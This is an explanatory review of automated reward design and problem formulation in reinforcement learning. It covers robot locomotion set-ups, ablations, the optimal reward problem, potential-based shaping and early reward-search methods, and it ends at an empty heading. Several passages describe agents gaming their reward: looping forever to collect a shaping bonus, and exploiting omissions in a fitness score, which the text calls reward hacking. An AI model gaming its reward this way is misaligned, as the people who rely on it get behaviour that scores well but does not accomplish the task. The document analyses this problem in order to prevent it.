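# Automating the Design of Reward Functions and Problem Formulation in Reinforcement Learning

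## What has to be decided before a reinforcement learning agent can train?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. It has produced programs that play Go at a superhuman level and controllers that let robots climb stairs. Before an agent can train, someone has to decide what it observes, what it can do, what earns it reward, when an attempt ends and under what conditions it practises. These choices are called the problem formulation. Engineers mostly make them by hand, trying one version after another. Since 2009, some researchers have tried to automate these choices with a search program that proposes a formulation, trains an agent under it and uses the outcome to guide the next proposal.

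### A robot learning to walk

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated ANYmal, a four-legged robot from ANYbotics, to cross slopes, stairs and obstacles at a commanded speed and heading. They then ran the trained policy on the real robot.

The simulator tracks the state, which includes the position, orientation and velocity of every part of the robot. The agent receives only an observation, a list of numbers computed from the state. For walking on flat ground, *Isaac Gym* (Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues, 2021), which describes Nvidia's simulator of that name, used 48 numbers: three each for the body's velocity, its rate of turning, the direction of gravity and the commanded motion; 24 for the angles and speeds of the twelve joints; and 12 for the agent's previous action. For rough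 ground, Rudin and colleagues added 108 measurements of the terrain around the robot.

A neural network, the policy, turns each observation into an action, here one number for each joint. The simulator then advances time by a fiftieth of a second and computes the training reward, which is higher when the robot moves as commanded and lower when it jerks its legs or bumps into things. This cycle repeats until the robot falls or 20 seconds (1,000 steps) have passed. Each such attempt is called an episode.

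The agent learns to maximise the return, a sum of rewards in which later ones count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ determines how much less a reward counts the later it arrives. Rudin and colleagues set it to 0.99, so at 50 steps a second, a reward one second away counts for about 60 percent as much as an immediate one, and a reward ten seconds away for less than 1 percent. The best value depends on the task. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, found 0.97 better for simple walking by two-legged robots and 0.99 better for imitating whole-body movements such as dances.

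The standard mathematical description of all this is the Markov decision process. The survey *Automated Reinforcement Learning (AutoRL)* (Parker-Holder, Rajan and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a tuple of seven items, (S, A, P, R, ρ₀, T, γ). S is the set of states and A the set of actions. P gives the next state for each state and action, R gives the reward, ρ₀ is the distribution of starting states, T is the set of states that end an episode, and γ is the discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. When the agent sees only part of the state, two more items describe the possible observations and how likely each one is in a given state. This applies to ANYmal, whose observations do not include the friction of the ground.

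Rudin and colleagues trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that many of the searches described later also use. PPO collects a batch of experience with the current policy, adjusts the network to make actions that went better than expected more probable, then repeats with a new batch. With 4,096 simulated robots running at once on one graphics processor, 1,500 of these updates took under 20 minutes. In that time the robots took about 147 million steps in total, equivalent to 34 days of walking.

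### Raw and engineered versions of each part

The tuple doesn't specify where its items come from, and someone has to design almost all of them. *Position* (Park, Margolis and Agrawal, 2024), which argues for automating this work, uses "environment shaping" to mean changing any part of the formulation to make a task learnable. Reward shaping, an older and narrower term, means only adding rewards that give useful signals before the agent completes the task. For each part of the formulation, *Position* compares a raw version, which takes little or no human design, with the engineered version people use in practice. For a walking robot, the comparison looks roughly like this.

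| Part | Raw version | Engineered version |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | The whole simulator state, as stored | 48 selected numbers, converted to the robot's own frame of reference |
| Actions | Twelve motor torques | Twelve target joint positions, which a controller converts to torques |
| Reward | A signal for the goal alone, often zero | Nine or more weighted terms for speed, smoothness, collisions and stride |
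| Early termination | None, or only a time limit | Reset when the robot's body hits the ground |
| Starting states | One standing pose | Varied poses and positions |
| Goals | One commanded velocity | A range of velocities, sometimes slow ones first |
| Simulated physics | Fixed friction and mass, no disturbances | Varied friction and mass, random pushes, terrain that gets harder |

The benefit of this engineering is clearest in the actions. In the raw version, the network directly outputs torques, the turning forces that the motors apply. In the engineered version, it outputs a target angle for each joint, and a simple controller computes the torque as a constant times the distance to the target, minus another constant times the joint's speed. This makes the joint behave like a damped spring. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (Dowdy and Chagas Vaz, 2026), which trains a smaller four-legged robot, the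 Unitree Go1, also multiplies the network's outputs by 0.2 and adds them to a standing pose. An untrained network therefore makes the robot stand with small movements instead of collapsing, which is a far better starting point for learning.

The engineered reward gives partial credit. Rudin and colleagues score forward and sideways speed with exp(−e²/0.25), where e is the gap between commanded and actual velocity in metres per second. The term is 1 for a perfect match, 0.37 for a gap of 0.5 m/s and about 0.02 for a gap of 1 m/s, so small improvements raise the score. A similar term covers turning. Of the other seven terms, six penalise things such as bouncing, high torques and knocks to the knees, and one rewards longer steps, mainly because they look better. The policy always learned to trot, but it often dragged a leg or held its body at an odd height until the researchers tuned the weight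 of each term.

Designers add some reward terms to fix failures they saw in earlier attempts. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz use 19 terms, with weights from 0.00002 to 100. The largest weight is on a penalty for joints that reach their limits, which they did for single time steps in earlier attempts. Another term was added because the robot scraped its calves on the ground when walking backwards. It is unclear how many such terms a task needs. Seo and colleagues note that reward designs for humanoid robots often had more than 20 terms, but they got robust walking on two different robots with fewer than ten.

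The rules for ending an episode also matter. A robot that has fallen over and stays down fills the training data with useless experience, so the engineered version resets it. A time limit needs different treatment. ANYmal's observations don't include the elapsed time, so neither the policy nor the network that predicts future reward can predict when the limit will arrive. If the algorithm treats the cut-off like a fall, it learns that good walking can suddenly stop earning reward. Rudin and colleagues instead add the predicted future reward when time runs out, which raised the total reward by roughly 10 to 20 percent.

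Choosing starting states and goals requires knowledge of the particular task. For example, shifting a robot's legs at random on rough terrain tends to put its feet inside the ground, so the usual workaround, described by Park and colleagues, is to start the robot on a small flat patch and let it walk off. Training can also follow a curriculum, which orders tasks from easy to hard. In Rudin and colleagues' curriculum, a robot moves up a level if it walks off the edge of its eight-metre square of terrain and down a level if it covers less than half the commanded distance. The step height of the stairs increases from 5 to 20 centimetres as the levels get harder.

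The last row of the table differs a little from the rest. Rudin and colleagues draw the friction for each robot at random between 0.5 and 1.25 and push the robots every ten seconds. This makes learning harder, but it is meant to produce a policy that still works on a real robot, whose physics no simulator matches exactly. Park and colleagues ask researchers to separate modelling the conditions the robot will face from shaping the task so that an algorithm can learn it.

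### Removing one part at a time

Park and colleagues tested how much each part of the formulation matters on three tasks from the collection released with Isaac Gym. AllegroHand is a robot hand that turns a cube to a target orientation, Humanoid is a two-legged figure that runs, and ANYmal follows velocity commands on flat ground. For each task, they trained one policy with the full engineered formulation and others with one part replaced by its raw version, then scored all of them in a fully raw environment. The tasks use different scales, so scores can only be compared within a column. Higher scores are better, which for ANYmal means closer to zero.

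| Part replaced by its raw version | AllegroHand | Humanoid | ANYmal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38,777 | 7,554 | −45 |
| Reward | 0 | 5,237 | −2,789 |
| Actions | 21,530 | 67 | −2,499 |
| Observations | 2,114 | 0 | −2,656 |
| Early termination | 0 | 705 | −43 |
| Starting states | 0 | 5,735 | −17 |
| Goals | 141,155 | not reported | −2,516 |

Most of the replacements severely hurt performance, and replacing the reward did not always do the most damage. Humanoid lost about 31 percent of its score with a raw reward, 99 percent with raw actions, and all of it with raw observations. Humanoid's engineered actions are already torques, so the raw version only removed a scaling factor, yet the score fell from 7,554 to 67. The raw simulator state holds more information than the engineered observations, but the extra numbers are mostly distractions, and the useful ones come in an awkward form. In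 the ANYmal code, for example, the engineered version converts the body's velocity from the simulator's fixed axes to the robot's own. With the raw state, the network has to learn that conversion as well as learning to walk.

Three replacements did no harm or helped. ANYmal did as well without early termination (−43 against −45) and slightly better from a single starting pose (−17). Park and colleagues write that early termination significantly improves training in all three tasks, but their ANYmal scores do not support this. AllegroHand scored more than three times as high when it trained on a single goal. This may be because the raw environment has one fixed goal, so a hand that trains only on that goal practises exactly what the test measures. The same reasoning should apply to ANYmal, but it did very badly when trained on a single goal.

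The table gives one number per case and no measure of spread, which matters little for a fall from 7,554 to zero but a good deal for a change from −45 to −17 on a scale that runs to −2,789. Parker-Holder and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning results vary widely between training runs, and that even a perfect set-up occasionally fails outright. The test also measures how much each part contributes only when every other part is already in its engineered form. Because the parts interact, the losses do not give a ranking that would hold for a task nobody has yet engineered.

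### Two loops, and why the outer one is expensive

Dowdy and Chagas Vaz, adding a penalty after watching their robot scrape its calves, were carrying out a search by hand. Park and colleagues, Parker-Holder and colleagues and several others write that search as an optimisation on two levels. Let f stand for a formulation, π for a policy and F for the fitness score, the measure by which the designer judges a trained policy, such as the share of episodes in which it completes the task. Then:

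Outer loop: choose f to maximise F(π(f))

Inner loop: π(f) = the policy with the highest expected return under f

The inner loop trains a policy to maximise the reward defined by one candidate formulation. The outer loop then uses the policy's fitness score to choose the next candidate, aiming to maximise that score. The fitness score is defined the same way for every candidate, even when the reward changes. A formulation that is easy to learn but doesn't match the task therefore gets a low fitness score, and the outer loop discards it.

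The second line is an idealisation, because no algorithm is sure to find the best policy. In practice, the outer loop scores a formulation together with one training algorithm, its settings and the randomness of training. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026) therefore define π(f) as whatever policy the algorithm returns, and average F over the randomness of training. Because the score depends on the algorithm, a search can tailor the formulation to that algorithm's quirks. Wolgast and Nieße (2025) warn of this in *A General Approach of Automated Environment Design*, which applies this kind of search to power grid control.

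The inner loop accounts for most of the computation. To evaluate a candidate, the search has to train a policy under it, normally from scratch, and should repeat the training with different seeds (the numbers that fix the randomness of a run) because results depend partly on luck. The resulting score measures how well the candidate did, but generally doesn't show how to improve it, such as which of 19 weights to change. Trying every combination is impractical. Wolgast and Nieße's search covers 15 design variables, which would give 32,768 combinations even if each had only two settings.

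Jaswal and colleagues run their searches on a modest budget. Each search tries 30 candidates with three seeds each, which takes up to 90 training runs of 15 or 25 million steps on their two robot tasks. A search takes six to seven hours, plus $3 to $11 in fees for the language model that writes the candidates. They identify training as the main computational bottleneck.

Such a search is practical only because simulation has become so fast. Rudin and colleagues list earlier work on walking over difficult ground that needed between 12 and 120 hours per policy. At 120 hours each, 90 runs done one after another would take 450 days. Rudin and colleagues needed only 20 minutes per policy, which brings the total down to 30 hours. On flat ground they needed four minutes, which brings it down to six hours. Not every task has benefited, and Park and colleagues mention recent robot controllers that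 take weeks to train, which they consider too long for much outer-loop search to be practical.

### Where the effort goes

Park and colleagues (2024) argue for automating the outer loop because, they say, most practitioners get a robot to behave by adjusting the environment and leave the learning algorithm alone. Park's master's thesis, *Towards Scalable Robot Learning without Physical Robots* (2025), likewise says that researchers spend far more effort on the environment than on tuning algorithms. Neither work measures how much time researchers spend on each. The main evidence in the 2024 paper is that the Isaac Gym tasks use simple networks and off-the-shelf algorithms in their default configurations. This is only partly right. Makoviychuk and colleagues train all the tasks with PPO, but their settings differ from task to task, including the size of the network, the number of steps between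 updates and the number of passes over each batch.

Improving the algorithm can also help a lot. Seo and colleagues kept their reward nearly the same across algorithms and replaced PPO with carefully tuned versions of two others, which reuse old experience instead of discarding it. Their humanoids learned to walk in 15 minutes, much faster than with PPO, and coped with frequent hard pushes that PPO struggled with. An earlier version of one of these algorithms had been unstable on humanoids until they tuned it.

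The claim is believable for robotics, since it comes from roboticists and all their examples are from that field. They assert that the same bottleneck exists in transport, finance and power management, but they do not test it there. Wolgast and Nieße's study of power grids gives some support. Their automated search kept the learning algorithm and its settings fixed, and it found formulations that consistently beat a hand-made one on five benchmark problems. This is good evidence that the formulation matters outside robotics and that a search can improve on a person's choice, but it does not show how power-grid engineers divide their time.

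## Why can a reward other than the goal itself train a better agent?

In most of Park and colleagues' tests, agents trained on an engineered reward became better at reaching the goal than agents trained on a bare signal for the goal. The bare signal describes the task more accurately, but a reward also has to guide the agent while it learns, and an accurate description of success can do that poorly.

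### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, proposed searching for the reward that guides an agent best. Their model was evolution. Natural selection favours animals that reproduce, but the animals themselves also find play and exploration rewarding, probably because these helped their ancestors to reproduce. In the same way, a designer can judge an agent by one measure and train it on another. Singh and colleagues define the optimal reward, R*, in a way that amounts to this formula:

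R* = argmax E[F(A(R))], over all R in 𝓡

R is a candidate reward function from the set 𝓡. A is the learning agent, including its algorithm. A(R) is the history of this agent learning under R in an environment drawn at random from a given collection. F gives that history a numerical fitness score, and E is the average score over environments and chance. "Argmax" means the R with the highest average.

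This is the two-loop search described earlier, but it searches only over rewards, and F scores the agent's whole lifetime, including its mistakes while learning. A reward that helps the agent learn faster therefore scores higher, even if the final behaviour is the same.

Their first experiment uses a six-by-six grid. Walls with gaps in them divide the grid into four areas. Food is always available in one corner and water in another, and the corners vary between environments. The agent can move, eat or drink. Eating stops its hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds one to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. After the agent drinks, it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

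The agent observes its position and whether it is hungry or thirsty. It lives for 75,000 steps and learns by Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the future reward from each action in each state (its Q-value). The candidate rewards depend only on hunger and thirst, so each is a set of four numbers between −1 and 1. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 of them. They scored each candidate at its best learning rate and amount of random exploration, so poorly chosen settings are unlikely to explain the differences in score.

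| Agent's condition | Reward in the best candidate |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1.0 |
| Neither | 0.5 |

Many candidate rewards beat the best one that depended on hunger alone, and all that did penalised a hungry agent for also being thirsty. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, the difference between the first two rows of the table, and only penalties close to that value did better than ignoring thirst. Some rewards made not being thirsty so valuable that the agent drank a lot and ate too little.

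In principle, the agent could learn the value of water from a reward for eating alone, because Q-learning eventually converges on the best policy. But drinking then leads to reward only after the agent has walked back to the food and eaten, and the agent has a limited lifetime in which to learn this. With the thirst penalty, drinking improves the agent's reward immediately.

A second experiment produced something like curiosity. Food sits inside two closed boxes, and the agent must open a box and eat on the very next step, before the food escapes. In one version, the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps, so no behaviour can earn fitness during that period. The best of 54,000 candidate rewards still penalised opening a box slightly less than other hungry states. The agent learned to open boxes while they were empty and began eating at a steady rate as soon as food appeared.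 An agent given the best reward based on fitness alone could only start learning once the food appeared.

Exhaustive search was feasible because these worlds are tiny. Later researchers used gradient and evolutionary methods to search larger sets of rewards.

### Rewards that make up for an agent's limits

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, explain these gains by the limits of the agent. They conjecture that an agent with unlimited computing power and memory would find the behaviour with the highest expected fitness if fitness were its reward, so no other reward could improve on it. A real agent falls short of this, and a different reward can lead it to better behaviour among the kinds it can manage. They test the conjecture about unlimited agents in one small world.

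That world is a grid of three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one of them, and when the agent eats it, a new worm appears in one of the other two. The designer's reward is 1 for each worm. The agent plans by looking a fixed number of steps ahead, so if the worm is further away than that, every action looks equally good and the agent moves at random. Sorg and colleagues added a bonus that is larger the longer ago the agent last took the same action in the same place, which makes the agent explore systematically. They searched for the best weights on the bonus and the reward for eating a worm.

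The agent never needs to plan more than eight steps ahead to reach a worm, so at a planning depth of eight or more, the designer's reward was already optimal and the bonus added nothing. At depth zero the agent doesn't plan, so no reward could help it. At depths in between, the best reward helped greatly, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning would.

Three further experiments gave the agent unlimited planning depth but limited it in other ways. The table's last column shows a strong comparison agent. In the first row, this agent remembers where it has already looked. In the other two rows, it is the best agent that avoids the troublesome area.

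| Limit (worms eaten per 1,000 steps) | Random moves | Designer's reward | Best reward found | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the worm only when standing on it | 6.0 | 0.009 | 74.5 | 115.3 |
| Cannot tell two dark squares apart | 4.4 | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
| Ignores how the worm's position affects the wind | 1.8 | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

In the first row, an agent trained on exactly what the designer wanted ate far less than one moving at random. With the exploration bonus, it kept checking the corridors and did much better, though not as well as an agent with a memory. In the dark room, the agent with the designer's reward kept entering and leaving on the same side because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. The best reward penalised going where the model's predictions were poor, so the agent took the long way round. That reward also worked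 well in the windy world, yielding 78.2 worms per 1,000 steps.

The fifth experiment deals with limited experience. A two-jointed arm has to swing its tip above a line, and the score is the total number of steps it takes to do this 50 times, including steps spent learning. Rewarding the agent for the height of the tip lowered this total in every version of the agent except the crudest.

These experiments show that a separate reward can help a limited agent a great deal, but they have weaknesses. Sorg and colleagues chose the components of each reward by hand, with the agent's particular limitation in mind, and the search set only the weights. They also compared the result with an ordinary agent rather than one with the best settings, which were intractable to find, so better settings might have produced some of the gain.

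If a good reward compensates for a particular agent's limits, the best reward depends on the agent as well as the task, an effect Wolgast and Nieße warn about. Changing the algorithm may therefore require a new search for a reward.

### How an added reward can change the task

Suppose an agent stands one step from a goal worth 5. To help it learn, the designer adds a bonus of 1 for every step towards the goal, with no penalty for retreating. The discount factor γ is 0.95. If the agent walks into the goal, it earns 5 + 1 = 6 and the episode ends. If it steps back and then forward again for ever, it earns 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, which is worth

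0.95 + 0.95³ + 0.95⁵ + … = 0.95 / (1 − 0.95²) ≈ 9.7

The best policy is now to never finish. This danger grows with the discount factor, because the return from looping is only 4.7 at γ = 0.9 but about 50 at γ = 0.99, the γ that Rudin and colleagues used for ANYmal.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested a bonus of this kind. They used PPO to train agents to cross a small grid divided by a wall or a line of lava with a single opening. The agents saw only the squares around them. When they received a bonus for getting closer to the goal and no penalty for moving away, no agent learned the task in any of the 20 runs, and the trained agents moved in loops in almost every episode.

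### Potential-based shaping

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a form of added reward that avoids this problem. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which gives each state a number, usually higher nearer the goal. For a step from state s to state s′, the agent receives its usual reward plus

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the example, let Φ be minus the number of steps to the goal, so it is 0 at the goal, −1 one step away and −2 two steps away. Entering the goal adds 0 − (−1) = 1, the same as the old bonus. Stepping back adds 0.95 × (−2) − (−1) = −0.9, and stepping forward adds 0.95 × (−1) − (−2) = 1.05. One round trip is worth −0.9 + 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.0975, and repeating it forever is worth 0.0975 / (1 − 0.95²) = 1.

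| Plan | Goal reward only | With the simple bonus | With the potential-based term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish now | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Step back once, then finish | 4.51 | 6.37 | 5.51 |
| Loop for ever | 0 | 9.74 | 1 |

The potential-based term adds exactly 1 to each plan, so finishing now is still best, by the same margin as before.

This works for any potential function because the added terms cancel when the agent sums them over an episode. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives the derivation for an episode of n steps. Written out, the discounted sum of the added terms is

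[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γⁿΦ(sₙ) − γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Mathematicians call this telescoping. What remains is

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The term Φ(s₀) depends only on where the agent starts, so no action can change it. If the final term is zero, every policy's return from a given start shifts by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), which leaves the ranking of policies, and therefore the best policy, unchanged. In an endless task with a bounded potential, the final term vanishes because γⁿ shrinks towards zero.

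In an episode that ends, the designer has to set the potential of every terminal state to zero so that the final term is zero. Grześ gives an example of what can go wrong without this step. An agent chooses between one exit with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and another with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the exit with no reward whenever γ is above about 0.1.

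The designer must also add the term to the original reward, not replace that reward with it, and must use the same γ as the agent's objective. In this basic form, the potential must depend on the state alone. Khabibullaev and Dandekar note that, without further knowledge of how the environment works and gives rewards, no other form of added reward is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

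### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem concerns the best policy and does not guarantee that an agent will find it sooner. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that adding a potential-based term to Q-learning has the same effect as adding the potential Φ to its initial estimates. The potential is in effect a first guess at how good each state is, which shortens learning if the guess is good and can greatly lengthen it if the guess is bad.

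In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava task, shaping raised or lowered the agents' final success rate depending on the potential used. With ten runs for each reward and a view of seven by seven squares, trained agents reached the goal in 76 percent of tests with the goal reward alone. Adding a potential based on the shortest path around obstacles raised this to 93 percent. A potential based on straight-line distance lowered it to 61 percent and did not reliably change learning speed. It also made agents die in lava more than twice as often early in training. Entering lava ends the episode, so the potential jumps from a negative number to zero and the agent gets an immediate bonus. Halfway to the goal, this bonus is about 0.5, compared with 0.12 for the best step forwards. The shaping terms balance out over a whole episode, but an untrained agent has not learned that yet.

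Even the shortest-path potential sometimes failed. On the easier task, which had no lava and a smaller view, three of ten runs with this potential never learned, while all ten runs with the goal reward alone succeeded. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested one explanation, but it was not enough to explain the failures, so the cause is still unknown.

In *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) prove that potential-based shaping leaves the average update of a basic policy-gradient method unchanged and can make individual updates noisier. PPO is also a policy-gradient method, but it has additional components, so the result does not rule out the gains that Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured.

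Preserving the best policy may also be the wrong aim for a limited agent. Sorg and colleagues point out that shaping is meant to help an agent reach the same final behaviour sooner, whereas their worm-hunting agents did best when they never stopped exploring. A search limited to potential-based shaping rewards might miss rewards that keep an agent exploring.

### Why the search needs a separate fitness score

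Many automated searches allow any form of reward. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of rewards written by language models, notes that its generated rewards are not potential-based and so carry no guarantee of leaving the best behaviour unchanged. Even a one-off bonus for reaching a milestone can change which behaviour is best. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) adds that the guarantee doesn't apply if a generated program replaces the original reward, unless someone proves a link between the two.

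A search with this freedom can speed up learning or change the task, and we can't tell which from the training reward. In the example above, an agent earns 9.7 by looping and only 6 by finishing, so a search that compared candidates by the reward their agents collected would choose the bonus that leads the agent to loop. It would also count multiplying every reward by ten as a tenfold improvement. A fitness score that counts completed episodes would instead give the looping agent zero.

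Gupta and colleagues build this check into their method. The inner loop trains a policy on a weighted mix of the original reward and the designer's hints, and the outer loop evaluates that policy by the original reward alone. If a hint misleads the agent, the outer loop can reduce its weight to zero.

The fitness score can be much simpler than the training reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark for automated reward search, notes that a yes-or-no signal for completing a task can be too sparse for a robot to learn from. The same signal can still be used to rank trained policies, as long as some of them succeed. But if the score omits something the designer cares about, the search won't select for it, and policies may exploit the omission, which is known as reward hacking.

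Another option is to search only among potentials. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) does this using a model that takes both images and text. Even a mistaken potential leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, and this remains true if the potential improves during training. The search would still need a fitness score to identify which potentials help, since Khabibullaev and Dandekar's agents sometimes learned worse with a valid potential than with none.

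## How were rewards searched for before language models?

Singh and colleagues found their best reward for the hungry and thirsty agent by testing 3,240 candidates, each a set of four numbers. If the reward could also depend on which of the 36 squares the agent occupied, a candidate would need 144 numbers. Even if each number had only two possible values, there would be more than 10⁴³ candidates. From 2010, researchers tried to avoid exhaustive search by evolving small reward programs, following gradients, and tuning reward weights with many training runs in parallel.

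### Evolving reward programs

Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, wrote each candidate reward as a small program. Genetic programming improves such programs by a process modelled on natural selection:

1. Generate a population of random programs.
2. For each program, let an agent learn from the rewards it computes, and record the agent's fitness.
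3. Select parents, favouring the programs with higher fitness.
4. Make new programs by changing parts of the parents at random or splicing two parents together.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new programs.

The experiments used Push, which Spector describes in *Genetic Programming with Push* as a language for programs that evolve. Its instructions take inputs from a stack and leave results there. For example, the program "thirst, −0.5, multiply" puts the agent's thirst (1 or 0) and then −0.5 on the stack, and replaces both with their product, so a thirsty agent gets a reward of −0.5. If the stack has too few numbers for an instruction, the instruction does nothing, so a program still runs after random changes.

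The programs took as input the agent's hunger, its thirst and its two coordinates on the grid. In some experiments, they also took irrelevant random numbers. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010), a two-page companion paper, doesn't show any evolved programs, so its evidence about what evolution found comes from varying these inputs. With hunger and thirst alone, the evolved reward beat the best one from Singh and colleagues' search, probably because it could use values between the ones they had tried. Adding the coordinates improved it slightly more, though this search had more possibilities to cover and lagged behind until about the tenth generation. Adding two or four irrelevant numbers slowed progress only a little.

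In a bibliography of genetic programming, W. Langdon describes the improvement in Niekum and colleagues' work as statistically significant but apparently slight when the environment stays the same. The improvement was larger when the environment changed during the agent's lifetime or when that lifetime was short. This fits the idea that a good reward mainly saves learning time, which matters most when the agent has little time to learn.

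Genetic programming needs only a fitness score from each agent, so it works with any learning algorithm. But every new program requires at least one more training run, which is practical on a 36-square grid but much less so for a robot. Niekum suggested that the approach might extend to larger problems, though these tests used at most eight inputs.

### Gradients for agents that plan

A gradient shows, for every number in the reward at once, whether raising it would improve the agent's results. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) used this to improve a reward during a single agent's lifetime. The method applies to agents that plan, like the worm hunters described earlier. These agents use the reward to score their possible actions, so the reward's parameters, η, determine behaviour much as the weights of a policy network would. At each time step, the algorithm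 does the following:

1. Plan a fixed number of steps ahead under the current reward, which gives each action a a score Q(a).
2. Choose an action at random, with a probability μ(a) proportional to e^(τQ(a)). A larger τ favours the high-scoring actions more strongly.
3. Receive the designer's reward, r.
4. Update a fading record of how η influenced recent choices: z ← βz + ∇μ(a)/μ(a), where ∇ is the gradient with respect to η.
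5. Update the reward: η ← η + αrz.

When the agent eats a worm, step 5 adjusts the reward so that the agent becomes more likely to repeat its recent actions. The gradient ∇μ(a) is difficult to compute because the planning procedure lies between the reward and the choice of action, but the agent can compute it while it plans. The gradient of an action's score is the gradient of its immediate reward plus the discounted gradient of the best next action's score, averaged over the outcomes the agent's model predicts.

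As before, agents that could plan far enough to reach any worm (six steps in this version) gained nothing from a new reward, while agents that planned fewer steps did significantly better when they adapted theirs. With a separate reward for every combination of observation and action, these shorter-planning agents all approached the best possible result. With a reward based on a few hand-chosen features, such as how long ago the agent last visited a place, agents that planned three to five steps ahead approached that result faster, but those that planned fewer than three never did.

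The method also worked when the agent's model was wrong. Sorg and colleagues gave some agents a map that left out the walls between corridors. All of them eventually found rewards that made up for the error, but learning took more than ten times as long. The agent with a planning depth of zero, which does not use the map, learned fastest.

Sorg and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges, typically to a reward that no small change can improve, although a very different reward might be better. The proof assumes a fixed model, step sizes that shrink over time, and an extra term in step 5 that keeps η small. The experiments used a constant step size, left out the extra term, and in some cases let the agent learn its model as it went, so only the experimental results support the method under those conditions.

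### Gradients through a learning step

Most modern agents do not plan with a model. They learn a policy network, and the reward affects their behaviour only through the changes it causes in that network. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, worked out a gradient for this case. Their training reward is the task's own reward plus λ times a bonus, r_η(s, a), which a second neural network with parameters η computes. Let θ stand for the parameters of the policy π, and let J be the expected return from the task's own reward alone. Each round has three steps:

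1. The agent acts under the current policy and records what happens.
2. The policy takes one step towards a higher training reward: θ′ = θ + α Σₜ Gₜ ∇θ log π(aₜ|sₜ), where Gₜ is the discounted training reward from time t onwards.
3. The bonus takes one step towards a higher task return: η′ = η + β ∇η J(θ′).

The bonus does not appear in J, but it influenced θ′ in step 2. The chain rule follows that path:

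∇η J(θ′) = ∇θ′ J(θ′) · ∇η θ′

The term ∇θ′ J(θ′) is an ordinary policy gradient, which shows how the task return would change if the new policy changed. The term ∇η θ′ shows how the new policy would have differed under a slightly different bonus. Only the bonus part of Gₜ depends on η, so

∇η θ′ = αλ Σₜ [Σᵢ₌ₜ γⁱ⁻ᵗ ∇η r_η(sᵢ, aᵢ)] ∇θ log π(aₜ|sₜ)

where the inner sum runs from time t to the end of the episode.

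For example, suppose an agent chooses once between left and right, and the task gives a reward of 1 for right. Training adds a bonus η for choosing right, which starts at 0. The policy chooses right with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so p is 0.5 at θ = 0. The gradient of the expected training reward with respect to θ is p(1 − p)(1 + η). With α = λ = 1, one update moves θ from 0 to θ′ = 0.25(1 + η), which is 0.25 when η = 0. The derivative of θ′ with respect to η is also 0.25. At the new policy, the derivative of the task return with respect to θ′ is 0.246. Multiplying the two gives the gradient of the task return with respect to η, 0.25 × 0.246 ≈ 0.06, which is positive, so the bonus increases.

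Strictly, estimating ∇θ′ J(θ′) requires fresh experience from the new policy. Zheng and colleagues avoid playing two episodes per round by reusing the old episode and correcting for the change in each action's probability.

They first tested the method on 15 Atari games, with five runs of 50 million steps per game. Agents with the learned bonus outscored ordinary ones on all 15, and by more than 10 percent on nine. On 13 games, they also beat agents that received a constant bonus for staying alive. The learned-bonus results are the best from up to 24 settings per game, while the ordinary agents used one default configuration, so some of the advantage may come from the extra tuning. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) lists the need for careful parameter tuning among the method's drawbacks.

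The second test is fairer because Zheng and colleagues did not tune the settings for each task. They trained five simulated robots with PPO, ten runs each, and made the task harder by giving the reward only every 20 steps. The learned bonus improved results on four robots and worsened them on the fifth, Ant. Policies trained on the bonus alone did about as well as policies trained on both the bonus and the task's own reward on three robots, worse on Hopper and better on HalfCheetah, so the bonus network had learned much of what the task required.

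This approach can fail if the agent never earns any of the task's reward. In this basic version, its estimate of ∇θ′ J(θ′) is then zero, so by the chain rule the bonus receives no useful update. A delay of 20 steps tests this only mildly, since the reward still arrives many times per episode. The gradient also accounts for only one policy update, so it ignores effects of the bonus that take longer to appear.

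### Gradients through the whole inner loop

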